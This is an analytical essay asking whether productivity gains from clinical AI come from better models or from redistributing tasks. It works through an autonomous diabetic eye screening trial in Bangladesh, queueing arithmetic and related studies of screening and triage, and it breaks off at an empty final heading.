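# Task allocation versus model capability in the productivity gains from clinical AI

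## What are the two explanations for productivity gains from clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that carries out or supports a step in patient care, such as looking for signs of disease in a scan or drafting consultation notes. Health services buy it partly because they hope to treat more people with the same staff. When a clinic's output rises after it adopts such a system, there are two possible explanations. The gain may come from how well the model does its task, or from a change in the division of labour after someone decided that a certain step no longer needs a specialist.

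A clinical pathway is an ordered series of steps from first contact with a patient to the end of diagnosis or treatment. One example is eye screening for people with diabetes, which can damage the retina at the back of the eye. A technician at the clinic photographs the retina. A specialist reads the image, decides whether the eye needs treatment, and either arranges it or asks the patient to come back in a year.

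Suppose the clinic installs an AI that reads retinal photographs. The specialist might look at its output and still examine every patient. This would catch some disease the specialist would have missed, but it wouldn't save time unless the output also made each examination quicker. Alternatively, the clinic could let the same AI send home everyone whose eyes look healthy, without the specialist examining them. The specialist would then have time to see other patients.

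### Why productivity is a concern

The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated in November 2026 that healthcare productivity grew by 1.1% in 2025 but was still 5.3% below its 2019 level. The estimate is provisional, and the confidence interval for 2025 growth runs from -3.6% to 5.7%, so a later revision could turn the rise into a fall. The government's funding settlement requires the National Health Service (NHS) in England to raise productivity by 2% a year, compared with a historical average of about 0.6%, according to *Productivity plan* (O'Mahony, 2026), a paper for the board of NHS England.

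Output per hour worked in American hospitals grew by only 0.1% a year between 1993 and 2023, and fell by 1.2% a year after 2019, according to *Private Community Hospitals Labor Productivity* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). These figures count stays and visits but don't measure quality. BLS suggests one reason for the slow growth is that simpler procedures have moved to outpatient care, and the remaining inpatients each need more attention. Something similar can happen when an AI takes the easy patients and leaves a specialist with the hard ones.

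### Output, workload and accuracy

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) defines a single clinic's productivity as the number of completed care encounters per hour of specialist time, counting only encounters whose quality is no worse than a human expert would provide. Without the quality condition, a clinic could raise its measured productivity by rushing patients and giving them worse care.

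Workload, by contrast, is the amount of work staff put in. In screening programmes, researchers often measure it by counting how many times a human reads an image. Workload can fall a lot without much effect on a department's output. In Norway, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) calculated that replacing one of them with AI would halve screen-reading, but the effect on radiologists' total workload would be only low to moderate, because a read takes 30 to 60 seconds and they spend much of their day on other tasks. Output depends on the bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the whole pathway, so time saved elsewhere may not allow the department to see any more patients.

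Model capability has two parts, scope and accuracy. Scope is the range of patients and findings a model can handle. Accuracy is usually reported as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the disease. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the test flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It clears 720 of the 900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 180. If only flagged people go on to a specialist, the specialist sees 270 people instead of 1,000.

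Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, at which a case is flagged. In the same example, a lower threshold might raise sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 70%. The test would then find five more diseased people but produce 90 more false alarms, and the specialist would see 365 people. The operating point belongs partly to each explanation because it changes the measured accuracy but is set by a person, and a sensible setting depends on who looks at the case next. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, recommends treating thresholds as an adjustable part of workflow design for much the same reason.

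### What the output can decide

The roles open to an AI differ in how much its output can settle before a clinician looks at the case.

| Role | What the output can decide | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Nothing by itself; it adds a marking, a measurement or a draft | Handle and decide every case |
| Triage | Who reviews a case, and when | Review cases in the order, or with the number of readers, that the AI sets |
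| Independent reader | One of two opinions on whether a patient needs more tests | Give the other opinion and settle disagreements |
| Autonomous | The patient's next step | See the patients whom the AI refers, and those it cannot assess |

Real systems don't fit neatly into these rows. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) tested two arrangements. In one, the AI acts as second reader whenever it agrees with the first human reader. In the other, it does so only when both agree that the woman needs no further tests. In both arrangements, a second human reads the case if the AI and the first reader disagree.

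Software can be classed as "autonomous" even if a physician must approve its recommendations. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to describe their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive software supplies data and augmentative software derives a new measure, such as a risk score, but neither draws a conclusion. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, at one of three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation. Level II software acts after giving the physician a chance to cancel, and Level III software acts and continues unless a physician intervenes.

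A Level I system therefore counts as "autonomous" even though it needs a doctor for every case. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, uses a stricter definition, under which a system is autonomous if its output can lead to clinical action without mandatory human review. This definition is the useful one for productivity, since a specialist saves little time on a case that still needs the specialist's decision. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a task, a setting and a set of permissions rather than of the software itself. On that view, the same model could occupy any row of the table.

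Some effects of an AI's role don't depend on the model's quality. In breast screening with two human readers, an AI that marks up images for both of them removes no human reads, while an AI that replaces the second reader removes half. The model's quality affects how many cases then need arbitration, where someone must resolve a disagreement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to integrate the technology, lists a 2023 study by Marinovich in which AI replaced the second reader at two thresholds. Initial reads fell by 50% at both thresholds, but the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 305% at one and by 113% at the other, which had higher specificity.

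### The allocation explanation

In *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, Ercole (2026) takes the first view, that productivity gains "depend on task allocation and pathway design, not model capability alone". He disputes what he calls an orthodoxy, the belief that benefits follow from applying ever more powerful tools to ever smaller tasks, but he does not claim that a poor model would be good enough.

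He argues that much of the cost of health care comes from coordination, which includes finding information, reaching decisions across services, checking work, and replanning when something changes. A tool can perform its step perfectly and still add to these costs, for instance if someone now has to check its output. O’Mahony, writing from inside the NHS, likewise complains that technology has too often created duplicate processes and more administration. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations account for this checking and repair in any claimed gain, and record what an AI may "generate, recommend, decide, or execute".

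In at least one study, a capable model did little in an assistive role. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an account of a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI scored better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but giving them its output brought no average improvement because they gave it too little weight. In an editorial publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation between the work of AI and that of radiologists.

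However, this evidence is about accuracy, and we can infer little from it about patients per hour. Ercole's only direct support for the productivity claim is a trial at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, where an AI could complete some visits without a specialist. His own study codes the tasks in job descriptions and does not measure any AI in use. It gives a reason to expect the claim to be true but does not test it.

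### The capability explanation

In its strongest form, the capability explanation accepts that roles matter but holds that they depend on how good the model is. No responsible clinic hands a reading to a model that misses too much disease. On this account, a good enough model makes reallocation possible, so crediting the productivity gains to the new division of labour overlooks the capability that allowed it.

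Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, put part of this into a formal model. Medical reports vary in difficulty, which follows a standard normal distribution. An AI of capability *q* can assist with a report once *q* reaches that report's difficulty. It can replace the professional's report only once *q* exceeds the difficulty by a further margin, δ, because a professional can catch the errors of an assistant and nobody catches those of a replacement. With δ = 1, the value in their illustration, and one report to replace per case, the shares work out as follows:

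| Capability *q* | Reports the AI can assist with | Reports the AI can replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average difficulty) | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |

Raising model capability from 1 to 2 adds 14 percentage points of assistance and 34 of replacement. If something like this holds, improvements to models that already assist well are worth more than they appear, because most of their effect is on what a clinic can delegate. However, the gap δ is assumed here, and its size in any real specialty would have to be measured. Fooken and colleagues also treat the number of human reviews that policy requires as a separate choice, so even in their model, capability allows the change from assistance to replacement but does not cause it.

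A model that recognises more diseases could also finish more visits. An AI that recognises one eye disease can finish a visit only when the patient doesn't need to be checked for anything else.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) presents a bolder version. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work tends to make the result worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine, that found this pattern. It also cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of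 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. If the argument is right, the human review that uses up specialist time doesn't improve quality either, and there is no case for keeping it.

The paper acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated encounters. Two of its authors also have a financial stake in clinical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in it and in OpenAI. The AMA rejects the paper's conclusion, and its August 2026 framework keeps physicians central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

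### Telling the two apart

Researchers can test the allocation claim by keeping the model the same and changing only its role. Abramoff and colleagues did this in the Bangladeshi clinic, where participants in both groups had the same AI examination but its result could end the visit only on randomly assigned days. The GEMINI study of breast screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), compared several workflows for one system. In its simulations at the same operating point, workload rose 4% with the AI as an additional reader and fell 44% with the AI doing triage. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a smaller change of role by randomising clinicians to consult one custom chatbot either before or after forming their own view.

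A test of the capability claim would do the reverse, keeping the role and permissions fixed while comparing two models that differ in accuracy or scope. For example, a hospital group could install an upgraded model at randomly chosen sites first and change nothing else.

Neither kind of trial can replace the other. A trial that gives the AI more authority must, for patients' safety, use a model already good enough for that role, so it cannot show what a weaker model would have done. A trial that swaps models in an assistive role may find no change in the number of patients seen because the specialist still sees all of them. The most informative experiment would test a weaker and a stronger model in both an advisory and a deciding role. If the stronger model raised output only when it could decide, the gain would depend on having both the stronger model and the authority to decide, and could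 not be divided into a percentage for each.

Most evaluations compare a clinic with AI to one without it. Even with randomisation, this comparison changes the model and the division of labour together. In an ordinary before-and-after study, other things in the clinic change too. O'Mahony reports that, compared with a year earlier, NHS spending on agency staff fell by 42% between April and November 2025 and planned hospital stays became 2% shorter, while productivity in acute hospitals grew by 2.6% in the first half of the financial year. A hospital that introduced an AI system that April would probably have looked more productive by the autumn even if the system had no effect.

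Much of the research on accuracy does not address this problem, because the studies did not change any patient's care. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, covered 21 studies, of which 18 were retrospective and one was a randomised trial.

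## What happened when an AI was allowed to complete eye examinations in a specialist clinic?

B-PRODUCTIVE, the Bangladeshi trial that Ercole cites, ran from March to July 2022 at the Deep Eye Care Foundation, a non-profit hospital in the city of Rangpur. The hospital's retina clinic had three specialists and took no appointments. Patients arrived through the day, and staff let them through to the specialists when the clinic looked quiet enough. They let in about 55 patients a day during the trial, but demand was far greater.

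Abramoff and colleagues used LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), a program that looks for diabetic eye disease advanced enough to need a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any medical specialty.

To examine a patient, an operator puts in drops that widen the pupils and then photographs the retina. The program checks the pictures and asks for new ones if the quality is poor. This takes about ten minutes, and within another minute the program gives one of three results:

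- disease present, refer to a specialist
- no disease present, test again in 12 months
- image quality insufficient, which happens after three failed attempts

The program could assess only patients who were at least 22 years old, had diabetes, and saw reasonably well with their better eye. People with a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, past retinal treatment, or persistent symptoms such as blurred vision did not qualify and saw a specialist as usual. Of the 2,109 patients with diabetes who came during the trial, 993 (47%) qualified, and all of them agreed to take part. They made up 17% of everyone who attended the clinic.

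### The same examination on every day

The trial's statistician randomly assigned whole clinic days, 51 to the intervention group and 54 to the control group. Assigning individual patients would not have worked, because patients per hour describes a whole clinic session. If half the patients in a waiting room could leave early, the other half would be seen sooner too.

Every participant had the full AI examination, on control and intervention days alike. On control days, they all then saw a specialist, whatever the result. On intervention days, participants the AI cleared went home, and only those with disease or unusable images saw a specialist. The software, the camera and the ten minutes of photography were the same every day, so they cannot explain a difference in output.

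Clinic staff learned which kind of day it was from an email just before opening. The specialists, the patients and the medical staff who controlled access did not know. A specialist might have guessed from how ill that day's patients were, but Abramoff and colleagues think this would have biased the results against the AI, since specialists would spend longer with more complex patients.

### What the trial found

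On intervention days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.80), compared with 1.14 (1.02 to 1.25) on control days, a rise of 40%. The count covers all diabetes patients, including those whom the AI could not assess. Both rates look low because the specialists spent much of the same time on patients without diabetes. Among all patients, the rate rose about 20%, from 3.36 to 4.05 visits an hour.

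Output was lower on Wednesdays and Thursdays than on Saturdays, but adjusting for the day of the week and for patients' age, sex and AI results barely changed the estimated gain.

A grader certified by Britain's National Health Service assessed the participants' eyes without knowing which group they were in. Measured against human grading, the AI had a specificity of 84.0% and a sensitivity of 93.9%, which means it will have sent some people home with disease. Abramoff and colleagues class this kind of comparison as a level 4 reference standard, well below level 1, which is based on how patients' disease later develops. The trial did not follow patients to see whether their sight suffered, so the claim that quality held up depends on this comparison and on earlier validation of the software.

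The specialists scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per intervention day and 0.70 per control day, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The additional visits did not appear to lead to more treatment, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase. All three specialists agreed that the AI saved time in their clinics. Every patient who went home after the AI examination was satisfied with getting the result from an AI.

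### Where the extra visits came from

The trial's published counts make it possible to separate the specialists' work from the AI's. The rates in the last two rows are total visits divided by total hours. They differ slightly from the published 1.14 and 1.59, probably because Abramoff and colleagues averaged the daily rates.

| Patients with diabetes | Control days | Intervention days |
|---|---|---|
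| Specialist hours | 819 | 763 |
| Visits to a specialist | 920 | 858 |
| – by trial participants | 499 | 163 |
| – by other diabetes patients | 421 | 695 |
| Visits that the AI completed alone | 0 | 331 |
| All completed visits | 920 | 1,189 |
| Specialist visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| All completed visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.56 |

The specialists saw 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain among these patients came from the 331 visits that the AI completed. Orbis, an eye-care charity whose staff helped to run the trial, announced that the AI had improved "health care worker efficiency" by 40%. That wording is misleading, because the specialists did not see diabetes patients any faster. The clinic completed more visits per specialist hour because some visits no longer required a specialist.

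The specialists did, however, see different people. Visits by diabetes patients outside the trial rose from 421 to 695, even though there were fewer intervention days. When a patient went home after the AI examination, the clinic became less crowded, and staff let in another person from the queue. Delegating the easy cases largely benefited patients the AI could not assess, because many of the newcomers had symptoms or known eye disease.

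The AI may not have caused all of the 20% gain among all patients. Its 331 visits account for only about two-thirds of that gain. The rest comes from the specialists seeing patients without diabetes, whom the AI never examined, at a faster rate. Subtracting the diabetes patients from the totals shows that the specialists saw 2.39 of these patients per hour on intervention days and 2.18 on control days. The difference may be chance, or the specialists may have had fewer idle moments. The 40% figure is unaffected.

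### The complexity-adjusted figure

Abramoff and colleagues also calculate a much larger gain, with specialist productivity rising by a factor of 2.65 when adjusted for how complex the patients were. It makes sense to adjust for complexity because a plain count of visits doesn't reflect that the AI leaves specialists with the harder cases.

The complexity score gives each eye no points for mild or absent disease, 1 for moderate or severe disease, 3 for the most advanced stage, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow, and 2 for swelling at the centre of the retina. The grader added the points for both eyes. Participants averaged 1.06 on control days. On intervention days, those who went on to a specialist averaged 2.80, because most people with a score of zero had gone home.

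According to the paper's methods, the adjusted figure is the clinic's productivity multiplied by average complexity. For the intervention group this would be 1.59 × 2.80, or 4.45, but the printed figure is 3.15. The printed figures fit a calculation that uses only the visits involving a specialist, which gives 1.12 × 2.80 = 3.15 for intervention days and 1.12 × 1.06 = 1.19 for control days. Because the specialists' rate was the same in both groups, the factor of 2.65 is the ratio of the two complexity scores.

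The scores come from trial participants, who made up 163 of the 858 diabetes patients whom specialists saw on intervention days. The calculation in effect gives the other 695 the same average score, 2.80. On control days, it gives the 421 diabetes patients outside the trial an average of 1.06. But intervention and control days were chosen at random, so the patients outside the trial were the same sort of patients on both, and there is no reason to think they were more than twice as ill on intervention days.

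If we instead assume that they averaged 2.80 on both kinds of day, adjusted productivity is 3.15 on intervention days and 2.09 on control days, a ratio of 1.5. As long as the assumed score is the same for both groups, a lower score gives a smaller ratio, and even a very high one gives at most 1.8. The factor of 2.65 is therefore too high.

The score also measures severity, not the time a patient needs, so a specialist who spends ten minutes confirming that someone's eyes are healthy gets no credit. Still, the specialists kept seeing the same number of diabetes patients per hour even though those patients were almost certainly sicker, and the 40% figure doesn't include that gain.

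### Would it work in other clinics?

The clinic's permanent queue was essential to the result. *Why healthcare productivity impacts health equity*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the trial by Abramoff's team, explains why. Most outpatient clinics book each patient into a slot. If an AI clears several of the morning's patients, the specialist has gaps in the day, but nobody is waiting to fill them. A scheduler would have to add slots beforehand, based on how much time they expected the AI to save, so the trial would measure the scheduler's expectations.

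This is a good reason not to randomise single days in a clinic with appointments. Researchers could still randomise whole clinics for a year and let each one adjust its bookings as it learned how many patients the AI was clearing. This would measure the managers' response along with the AI's effect, but a health service would want to know about both. According to the post, in the United States only emergency departments work like the Rangpur clinic, so an American eye clinic that installed the same software without changing its bookings might see no gain.

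The AI's completed visits also covered less than the specialists' did. The specialists measured pressure inside the eye and examined its front as well as the retina, while the AI looked for one disease. As a precaution, everyone the AI cleared was advised to book a general eye examination in three months, although the software's normal advice is to return in a year. The published count does not include these later appointments. If most of the 331 patients had returned to the same specialists, much of the work would have been postponed rather than saved. This matters less in routine use, with a yearly check.

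The measure also leaves out camera operators' time. At ten minutes each, photographing the 494 participants on intervention days took about 82 hours. If this is added to the specialists' 763 hours and the total is compared with a clinic that does no AI examinations, the gain falls from about 39% to 25%. Whether this adjustment is fair depends on which staff are scarce. In Rangpur, retina specialists were the bottleneck, and an operator could learn the job from an online course and remote lessons. The 82 hours would matter more in a clinic that struggled to hire technicians.

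The study also included only three specialists at one hospital, which is a limited basis for a general estimate. Abramoff and colleagues acknowledge this and urge caution in applying the result to other settings, conditions and AI systems.

The trial's lead author, Michael Abramoff, also has a financial interest in the result. He created LumineticsCore and is founder and executive chairman of the company that makes it, Digital Diagnostics, according to Optometry Times' *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*. Random assignment, masking and a main outcome fixed in advance protect the 40% figure fairly well against bias. They protect less against the choice of a favorable secondary measure, and the factor of 2.65 looks like an example of this.

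### Later studies of autonomous eye examinations

Research since B-PRODUCTIVE has mostly measured whether patients get examined and go for treatment, and at what cost, rather than visits per specialist hour. In many American clinics, the bottleneck is attendance, because patients with diabetes never get to a specialist.

The ACCESS trial tested the same software on this problem. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 who were attending a diabetes centre. One group had the AI examination during the visit, and the other received a referral to an eye-care provider and scripted advice about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group (the analysis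 excluded one person who had joined another study).

The AI flagged 25 people, and 16 of them went on to see an eye-care provider. Providers saw 18 people from the referral group, none of whom had diabetic eye disease. The providers' workload was similar for both groups, but in the AI group it was enough for everybody to be examined. Many of the AI's referrals were still false alarms. A specialist's review of the images put the AI's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 people flagged did not have the disease.

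We can't tell from ACCESS how much of this was due to the AI, because the AI group was examined on the spot while the others had to arrange an examination somewhere else on another day. A camera in the diabetes centre with a human reading the pictures remotely would also have saved patients the extra trip. Wolf and colleagues considered this comparison and decided against it, partly because the quality of remote reading varies so much.

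A trial in Rwanda was closer to B-PRODUCTIVE's design because everyone in it had an AI examination. Among patients with signs of disease, one group received their results immediately and the other received them three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with ACCESS and four non-randomised studies. On average, AI-assisted pathways raised attendance by 24 percentage points, but the results varied widely.

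The largest gains, of 37 and 42 points, came from the two studies in which clinics had previously referred every patient with diabetes and now referred only those whom the AI flagged. Where a human was already grading images, the gains were between 12 and 24 points. Leigh and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from redesigning the pathway as well as from the diagnostic technology. Their data fit this view but can't prove it, because some clinics added reminders or scheduling calls at the same time, and people who have just been told they have a disease are more likely to attend than people on a routine referral. An immediate result also doesn't strictly require an AI, since a human grader on site could give one.

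The studies also show that an AI's usefulness can depend heavily on whether patients are given eye drops before being photographed. In Rangpur every participant had drops, and only 34 of the 993 (3.4%) had unusable images. Leigh and colleagues list an American study of the same software, without drops, in which 35% were unusable. Hanhart and colleagues give a range of 12% to 43% for photography without drops. Age also matters, since ACCESS used no drops and had no unusable images among its young patients. Under B-PRODUCTIVE's rules, anyone with an unusable image still sees a specialist, so a clinic that skipped the drops to save a few minutes could lose much of the time it hoped to free.

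Evidence from ordinary use in adults is weaker because nobody assigned the AI at random. Optometry Times reports that between 2019 and 2021, yearly testing for diabetic eye disease rose by 7.6 percentage points more at Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted LumineticsCore than at those that did not. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), a later study of 3,745 adults, linked the AI programme to more at-risk patients reaching eye care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that 393 of the adults came through AI screening and 3,352 through an ordinary referral. All of them had visited the eye institute, so we can't tell from these figures how many people each route failed to bring in.

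A Spanish tool, NaIA-RD, allows a rough comparison of two roles for the same software. In a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, general practitioners detected disease better when they used it as an aid. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that autonomous use cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter. This figure measures workload rather than extra patients seen, but it is consistent with the Rangpur result.

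Whether autonomous examinations are worth their cost depends heavily on how many patients a site has. In children's diabetes clinics, the AI starts to save money at 241 patients a year, according to *Cost-effectiveness of AI for pediatric diabetic eye exams* by Ahmed, Dai and colleagues. Below that, the camera and software cost more than they save, by up to $242 per patient.

*Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) modelled AI, remote human reading and ordinary visits to an eye-care professional over five years. In the model, the AI strategies completed three times as many screenings as ordinary visits, and at least seven times as many patients started treatment. But for a large health system willing to spend $800 per patient over the five years, ordinary visits were the most cost-effective choice at every volume from 250 to 14,000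 patients. At $3,500 per patient, the most cost-effective choice was remote human reading at sites with up to 1,393 patients and AI with a fixed camera at larger sites.

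## How do accuracy and task allocation each translate into patients seen?

The gain in Rangpur follows from simple arithmetic, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a more accurate model or a broader role would have been worth there. Suppose a clinic is saturated, which means that somebody is always waiting, and that a specialist completes *r* visits an hour. Let *s* be the AI-completed share, the fraction of all patients whose visit the AI finishes without a specialist. If the clinic completes *P* visits per specialist hour, the specialist handles (1 − *s*) × *P* of them. With a permanent queue this number always equals *r*, so:

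(1 − *s*) × *P* = *r*

*P* = *r* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The AI-completed share, *s*, is the eligible share multiplied by the fraction of eligible patients whom the AI clears. On intervention days in Rangpur, 494 of the 1,189 patients with diabetes were eligible (41.5%), and the AI cleared 331 of those 494 (67.0%), so *s* = 331 ÷ 1,189 = 0.278. This gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.278) = 1.39, a gain of about 39%.

This agreement with the trial doesn't prove the formula, because *s* comes from the trial's own results. The numbers have to match as long as the specialists see diabetes patients at the same rate with and without the AI, which they did. A clinic that wants to use the formula for itself needs four things to be true:

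- Another patient is always ready to take a freed place.
- Specialists are the bottleneck, so the camera and its operator can keep up.
- The patients left for the specialists take as long, on average, as patients did before.
- People whom the AI clears don't soon come back to the same specialists.

The assumption about visit length is probably the weakest, since healthy patients may be quick to examine. If the people the AI cleared in Rangpur had needed half as much specialist time as the others, removing 28% of the patients would have removed 16% of the work, and the gain would have been 19%. But the specialists kept up their rate, so the clinic seems to have got close to the full saving.

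Dai and Abràmoff published the derivation in *Incorporating Artificial Intelligence into Healthcare Workflows*. They add a version with easy and hard patients, where the gain is smaller because the AI leaves the specialist with the hard ones. In some cases the gain even shrinks as more patients become eligible. This could happen in a clinic that must keep waits below a limit, as theirs must, because each slow visit delays everyone behind it. It can't happen in a clinic with an endless queue and no limit on waits, since sending a patient home never adds to the specialist's work.

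### Changing one input at a time

The table applies the formula to the Rangpur counts, changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Change | Visits the AI completes, out of 1,189 | AI-completed share | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the trial) | 331 | 27.8% | 39% |
| The AI only advises | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect sensitivity | 326 | 27.4% | 38% |
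| Perfect specificity | 393 | 33.1% | 49% |
| 35% of images unusable | 226 | 19.0% | 23% |
| Twice the eligible share | 662 | 55.7% | 126% |
| Twice the eligible share, but the AI clears newcomers half as often | 497 | 41.8% | 72% |

An AI that only advises completes no visits, so *s* is zero however accurate the AI is. It could still raise output by making the specialists faster, but it would have to shorten the average visit by 28% to match the 39% increase.

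With perfect specificity, the AI would have completed about 393 visits instead of 331, for an AI-completed share of 0.331 and a gain of 49%. Of the 494 participants, 471 had usable images. The AI's sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity 84.0%, so it cleared 6.1% of people with disease and 84% of people without. For it to have cleared 331 people in total, about 83 of the 471 must have had disease and 388 must have been healthy. It wrongly flagged 16% of the healthy people, or about 62, whom a model with perfect specificity would also have cleared.

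Perfect sensitivity would lower the gain slightly, because about five people whose disease the AI missed would go to a specialist instead of going home. A program that cleared every eligible patient without assessing them would produce a gain of 71%. The definition of productivity that Abramoff and colleagues use therefore needs its quality condition.

The row on unusable images uses the failure rate from the American study in which patients had no eye drops. The model is the same in that row, but the gain falls by 16 percentage points, more than perfect specificity would add.

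Doubling the eligible share gives *s* = 2 × 0.415 × 0.670, or about 0.557, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.557) = 2.26. The effect is large partly because output grows faster than *s*. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the gain from 11% to 25%, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the gain from 100% to 150%. In Dai and Abràmoff's example, 95% of patients are eligible, disease prevalence is 30%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 80%, so *s* is 0.56. Their formula then gives a 127.5% increase, which they misprint as 27.5%.

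Under Rangpur's eligibility rules, even a perfect model would have produced a gain of only about 50%, and the model used was already accurate enough to achieve most of that. Accuracy still mattered, because with a specificity of 50% the gain would have been about 20%.

### Widening eligibility

Doubling the eligible share is sometimes a matter of changing policy. The trial's registered plan was to admit patients from the age of 18, but Abramoff and colleagues raised the minimum age to 22 to match the FDA's authorisation. The ACCESS trial used the same software on children, so the rule probably excluded some people in Rangpur whose eyes the software could have assessed.

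Other exclusions reflect the model's limits. People with persistently blurred vision, for example, may have a problem unrelated to diabetes, so the clinic would need a model with wider scope to include them. It would also need permission to rely on that model, which means the increase from 39% to 126% depends on both model capability and task allocation. The 126% figure is almost certainly too high, because the newly eligible patients would be sicker and the AI would clear a smaller share of them. If it cleared them half as often, the gain would be 72%.

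Scope looks even more important when we count everyone who came to the clinic. The AI's 331 visits were only 11% of the 3,013 visits on intervention days, which by the formula is worth a gain of 12%. (The measured 20% also includes the specialists' faster rate with other patients.)

The eligible share can also change once the AI is in use. On control days, 54% of the clinic's diabetes patients were eligible, and the AI gave 64% of them the all-clear. With those figures, the formula predicts a gain of 54%, but the actual gain was 39%. The forecast was too high because the freed places went almost entirely to people the AI couldn't assess, which brought the eligible share down to 42%. The number of eligible patients stayed between nine and ten a day. The reason isn't clear from the published figures, but perhaps nearly all the eligible people who turned up were already being seen.

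### Speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck

The formula assumes that the AI speeds up the step that limits how many patients the clinic can see. If it speeds up a different step, there may be no benefit. Suppose ten people a day need a CT scan after an X-ray. The scanner can take ten people a day but has a two-week backlog, and an X-ray report takes two days. The hospital then buys an AI that reports X-rays immediately.

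| | X-ray | Report | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 16 |
| With immediate reports | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 16 |

Everybody joins the queue for the scanner two days earlier, but the scanner still takes ten people a day in the same order, so each patient is scanned on the same day as before. Only the waiting list changes, growing from 140 names to 160. Two extra scans a day would clear that list in 80 days without any AI.

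A hospital could do better by letting the AI change the order of the queue, so that people with suspicious X-rays go first. They would get their scans sooner and others later, but the total number of scans would stay the same. In a trial in England, however, AI prioritisation of chest X-rays did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis.

Reordering scans helps more when the queue is long, so the benefit can vary with the time of day. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied a triage AI at an American academic hospital. The software flags scans that suggest pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and moves them to the front of the radiologists' reading queue. Among patients who had a clot, the average time from scan to first report during working hours fell from 68.9 minutes before the hospital introduced the AI to 46.7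 minutes afterwards. On nights, weekends and holidays, the average fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could easily be chance.

This is probably because the radiologists were much busier in working hours. A new examination of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes then and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and reading one took a little over six minutes. If three radiologists were on duty, as Thompson and colleagues assumed for their simulation, they would have been busy about 94% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times. Moving an examination to the front of the queue saves little time when the queue is short. In the simulation, adding a fourth radiologist in working hours, which would leave the radiologists busy about 71% of the time, cut the AI's saving to almost nothing.

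The model's accuracy also affected the saving, which was zero if the AI flagged either no scans or all of them, with a plateau in between. But a department could have sped up reports for people with clots by much the same amount by hiring more staff.

This is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and the confidence intervals for the two savings overlap (5.9 to 38.6 minutes in working hours, −11.1 to 16.7 outside them), so the savings may not really differ. Thompson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the examinations because staff had entered a scan time later than the report time. I put more weight on the queueing logic than on the exact minutes.

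### Shorter tasks and longer waits

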